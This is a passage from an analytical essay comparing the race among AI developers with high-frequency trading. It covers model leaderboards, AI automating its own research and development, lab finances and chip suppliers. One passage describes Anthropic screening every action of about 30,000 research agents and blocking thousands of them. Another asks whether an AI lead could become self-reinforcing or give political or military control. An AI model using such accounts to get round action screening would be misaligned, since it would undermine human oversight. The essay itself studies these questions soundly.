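Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced four weeks earlier. OpenAI took three weeks to pass the score that had led on 27 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

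The ranking of companies is steadier than the ranking of models. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Anthropic was also first on 1 September, on an older version of the index. A company with a small lasting advantage would produce a record like this if the timing of releases added a lot of noise. Three months of data aren't enough to distinguish such an advantage from luck, which was difficult even with five years of Swedish data.

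Well-informed observers had expected Google to stay behind. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that Google's most powerful model was months late. In August, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's odds of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero". The forecasting company FutureSearch put Google about 12 months behind. In a 16 October update to its *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), FutureSearch still expected a Gemini model to top the index for the first time around November 2027, but one did so 12 days after the update.

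People carry knowledge between AI developers as they do between trading firms. Fortune (2026) reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. But Mike Frantzen, whose analysis of 157 model releases and 171 personnel moves is cited by FutureSearch, found that developers that lost a larger number of senior staff went on to build better models than their peers. He argues that everyone recruits from the winners, while a developer's lasting advantage lies in its training systems and its hundreds of less famous staff. If he is right, a rival can't catch up just by hiring a few famous researchers.

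How far the others trail the leader depends on the measure. When Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests with harder ones in October, the gap between the best model and the best "open-weight" one, which anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12. Most of that increase came from the change in tests. Even 12 points understates the gap, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot hadn't yet released for download. The best open-weight models already available for download were 26 points behind.

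Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design and finance. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, two Google models held the top two places in the week of 9–15 November, with scores of 1526 and 1522. 凤凰网 reported that the best Chinese model scored 1487. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the top model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time. That lead is narrow, but Arena measures what people like, and many people can't tell a good answer from an excellent one.

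All these rankings leave out models that developers keep to themselves. The London message log similarly recorded no race when one firm was so far ahead that no other firm tried to compete. If a developer used its best model only for its own research, the public rankings could show a close contest while the real gap widened. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place when Google had released it only to selected users.

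Faster progress also means that the same lead in time gives a larger lead in ability, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The top score on another index, kept by the research group Epoch AI, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A rival three weeks behind in 2026 may therefore be further behind in ability than a rival three weeks behind in 2023.

### Conversion: whether a lead can feed itself

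The biggest difference between the races in AI and high-frequency trading is that AI has no known nearby limit on improvement, and a good model can help build the next one. In trading, no signal can travel faster than light, and a microwave link doesn't help anyone design a faster one. Trading firms therefore ran out of large improvements within a few years and competed over nanoseconds.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March according to Soni (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, but Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any part of it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the Anthropic post that announced the estimate, says that AI has begun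 to automate more of the process of building itself.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the original time, which makes research about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller if researchers have to check what Claude does or spend much of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments.

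Google DeepMind has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work. But on 29 November the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

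Both statements could be true if "recursive self-improvement" only means, as The News International explains it, that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could then contribute to every model without making the lab much faster overall. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment, while the other statement comes from an interview about quicker releases. But both statements also suited their purposes, since a safety report is more reassuring if it finds no acceleration, and the head of a company can impress people by claiming some.

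Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Researchers disagree about how much faster people must work for progress to double. Anthropic thinks it would take about ten times the productivity improvement it observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, takes this to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, which it considers far too high. Redwood guesses about five times as fast, and thinks a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight.

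To compare these figures, assume that progress rises as a fixed power of research speed. If working k times as fast doubles progress, then working four times as fast multiplies it by 4^(ln 2 / ln k):

| Estimate | Research speed needed to double progress | Progress if researchers work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times |
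| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |

None of this widens a lead if rivals get the same help. If the leader's AI makes its researchers four times as fast and the follower's AI makes its own three times as fast, then on the same assumption the leader progresses 6% to 13% faster than the follower and adds three to seven weeks to its lead in a year. Google took about that long to go from Gemini 4 Argon to a model that topped the index. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the leader's better models keep increasing its advantage in research speed, which would make the lead grow much more. The lead would grow less if the follower copied some of the leader's discoveries.

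A lead in AI is also easier to turn into wealth in other industries than a lead in trading. A trading strategy can use only a limited amount of money, but the same AI model can write software, design drugs and plan a military campaign. Political or military control would still require people to hand over power or fail to defend it, which has little to do with company revenue.

### Constraint: who could stop a leader

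During the Flash Crash, exchanges paused trading, and afterwards they cancelled the worst trades. They could do this because every order passes through their computers. AI developers don't share a system like this. They train models in data centres that they own or rent, in several countries, and nobody can cancel a discovery or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Governments have some power over developers on their own territory. FutureSearch mentions a 30-day federal review as the last step in launching any leading model in the United States. But during the review, a developer can still use the model for its own research, which is how a lead would produce a larger one. A government also cannot stop another government's project the way India stopped Jane Street.

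AI companies have some internal checks. According to Anthropic's September post, which Soni summarised for Reuters, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main research platform at any one time in August, and the company screened each action before the agent took it. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. US brokers must screen orders in a similar way, but a regulator wrote that rule and fined Knight Capital for breaking it.

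Anthropic has also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complies. In trading, by contrast, a leading firm went to court to stop an exchange from making speed less valuable, while slower rivals supported the change. It's unusual for a leader to ask for limits, but it isn't necessarily a sacrifice, because a pause that binds everyone leaves the leader in front. A pause would still give governments time to set up the kind of authority that exchanges have had from the start.

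### What Anthropic's accounts show

If AI developers are in the same kind of arms race as trading firms, their revenue should hold up, but the cost of keeping up should absorb it. Anthropic's updated filing for its stock market listing, released on 2 November 2026, seems at first to fit this pattern. Revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, as *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes. The loss was $567 million, so operating costs were about 3% higher than revenue. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the cost of running the business because it was mostly an accounting charge.

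Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. Four quarters like the latest would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than those payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total.

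A company building factories for a fast-growing market could have similar accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it was a year earlier, and it needs computers to serve its customers. A trading firm's new cable mostly changes who gets the $20 from a stale quote, whereas a new data centre can also do useful work. Measuring how much of the prize AI developers spend on the race would require separating the computing that serves customers from the computing that trains new models to keep up with rivals, because the headline totals combine the two.

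Even if AI developers together spent as much on the race as the prize is worth, one of them could still end up controlling the market, as contest theory showed earlier. But their heavy spending suggests that they think they are closely matched.

The timing of the spending also differs. Trading firms mostly paid for speed out of existing profits. Anthropic has committed to pay for computing years ahead, so it couldn't cut costs quickly if its growth stalled. A developer in that position might have to sell itself to a competitor, which would leave fewer companies in the race even if none had a decisive technical lead.

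### Whether chip and data-centre suppliers are the new exchanges

Exchanges collect much of what trading firms spend on speed, and chip makers and data-centre owners collect much of what AI developers spend on computing. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic has committed roughly $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years from 2027, an average of $40 billion a year. FutureSearch also cites a Morningstar estimate of about $15 billion a year for Google's sales of access to its Gemini models. Google could therefore earn more by renting computers to a competitor than by selling its own AI. Even SemiAnalysis, which had dismissed Google's models, expected Google's cloud business to be the main winner.

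For now, suppliers can also charge high prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply.

But an exchange is the only seller of space beside its matching engine, and no chip maker has a comparable monopoly. An AI developer can choose between several chip designs and put its data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity. Anthropic's contract with Google, for example, covers up to a million of Google's own chips, which compete with Nvidia's. If supply catches up with demand, some of these suppliers could end up like Spread Networks, whose expensive cable lost its lead to microwave links within months.

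While chips remain scarce, though, a supplier has to decide who gets them, and so helps decide who leads. Exchanges mostly lack this influence because they sell the same connection to any firm that pays. Google allocates chips among companies that compete with its own AI lab. Suppliers, as well as developers, could therefore gain a dominant position in AI.

### Two replies

People who expect a decisive lead can reply that trading is too narrow to tell us about general capability. Speed helps a trading firm win one kind of contest, for a limited prize, and doesn't help it become faster still. A more capable AI could help with almost everything its owner does, including research on the next AI. They can also point out that their theory predicts close rankings for now. In the earlier model of two projects three months apart, almost all of the gap opened at the end.

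This reply is convincing about conversion, because trading has no equivalent of AI that improves AI. It is less convincing about persistence, because the ways rivals catch up, such as buying the same equipment and hiring away staff, don't depend on how general the technology is.

Sceptics can answer that today's close rankings, even if the theory predicts them, aren't evidence for the sudden gap it predicts later. Evidence for that would be the leader's research speeding up more than its rivals', or competitors taking increasingly long to match each new top score. So far there's little sign of either. Claude's share of leading research at Anthropic rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August, but Google still took first place in October.

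AI's growing skill at research is well established. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. It also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. When Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes a split between people who expect rapid acceleration and people who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

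The public evidence doesn't settle whether a lead in AI would reinforce itself. The sceptics are right that those who expect this must supply the evidence, since such a lead would be something new. But waiting for that evidence is risky, because if the gap opens as late as it does in the model of two projects, there may be little time left to act.

### Choosing a case that ended without a monopoly

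Trading may also be a misleading example if someone picked it because it had no monopoly. In that case, it is no evidence of how often small leads produce monopolies, because the person would have found such a case whether that happens in 10% of industries or in 90%.

Trading is worth studying because the leads are tiny and computers recorded the races. It also wasn't obvious in advance how the evidence would turn out, since the 2014 draft on S&P 500 futures described a winner-takes-all industry. Choosing a convenient case matters less for evidence about how competition works, because Swedish firms overtook others by buying a better connection regardless of what happened in other industries. But trading can't provide an estimate of how often small leads become large ones.

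In web search, by contrast, one company came to dominate. Google launched in 1998, several years after its first rivals, with better results. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about nine queries in ten. Its advantage was partly self-reinforcing, because each search gave Google more data to improve its results. It also spent heavily to keep its lead, paying more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and it remained very profitable.

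AI developers can learn from their users too, and some people may stay with the first assistant they try. Business customers seem less attached. Artificial Analysis describes a version of GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, that splits its work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It scores only two points below the best coding agent and costs half as much. A customer that uses two suppliers can easily move work from one to the other, which makes this part of the AI market look more like trading than search.

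Google's lead in search also lasted, but did not put it ahead in everything else. Search gave Google two decades of profits and some of the largest computing facilities in the world, but in the summer of 2026 Google was behind two much younger companies in AI.
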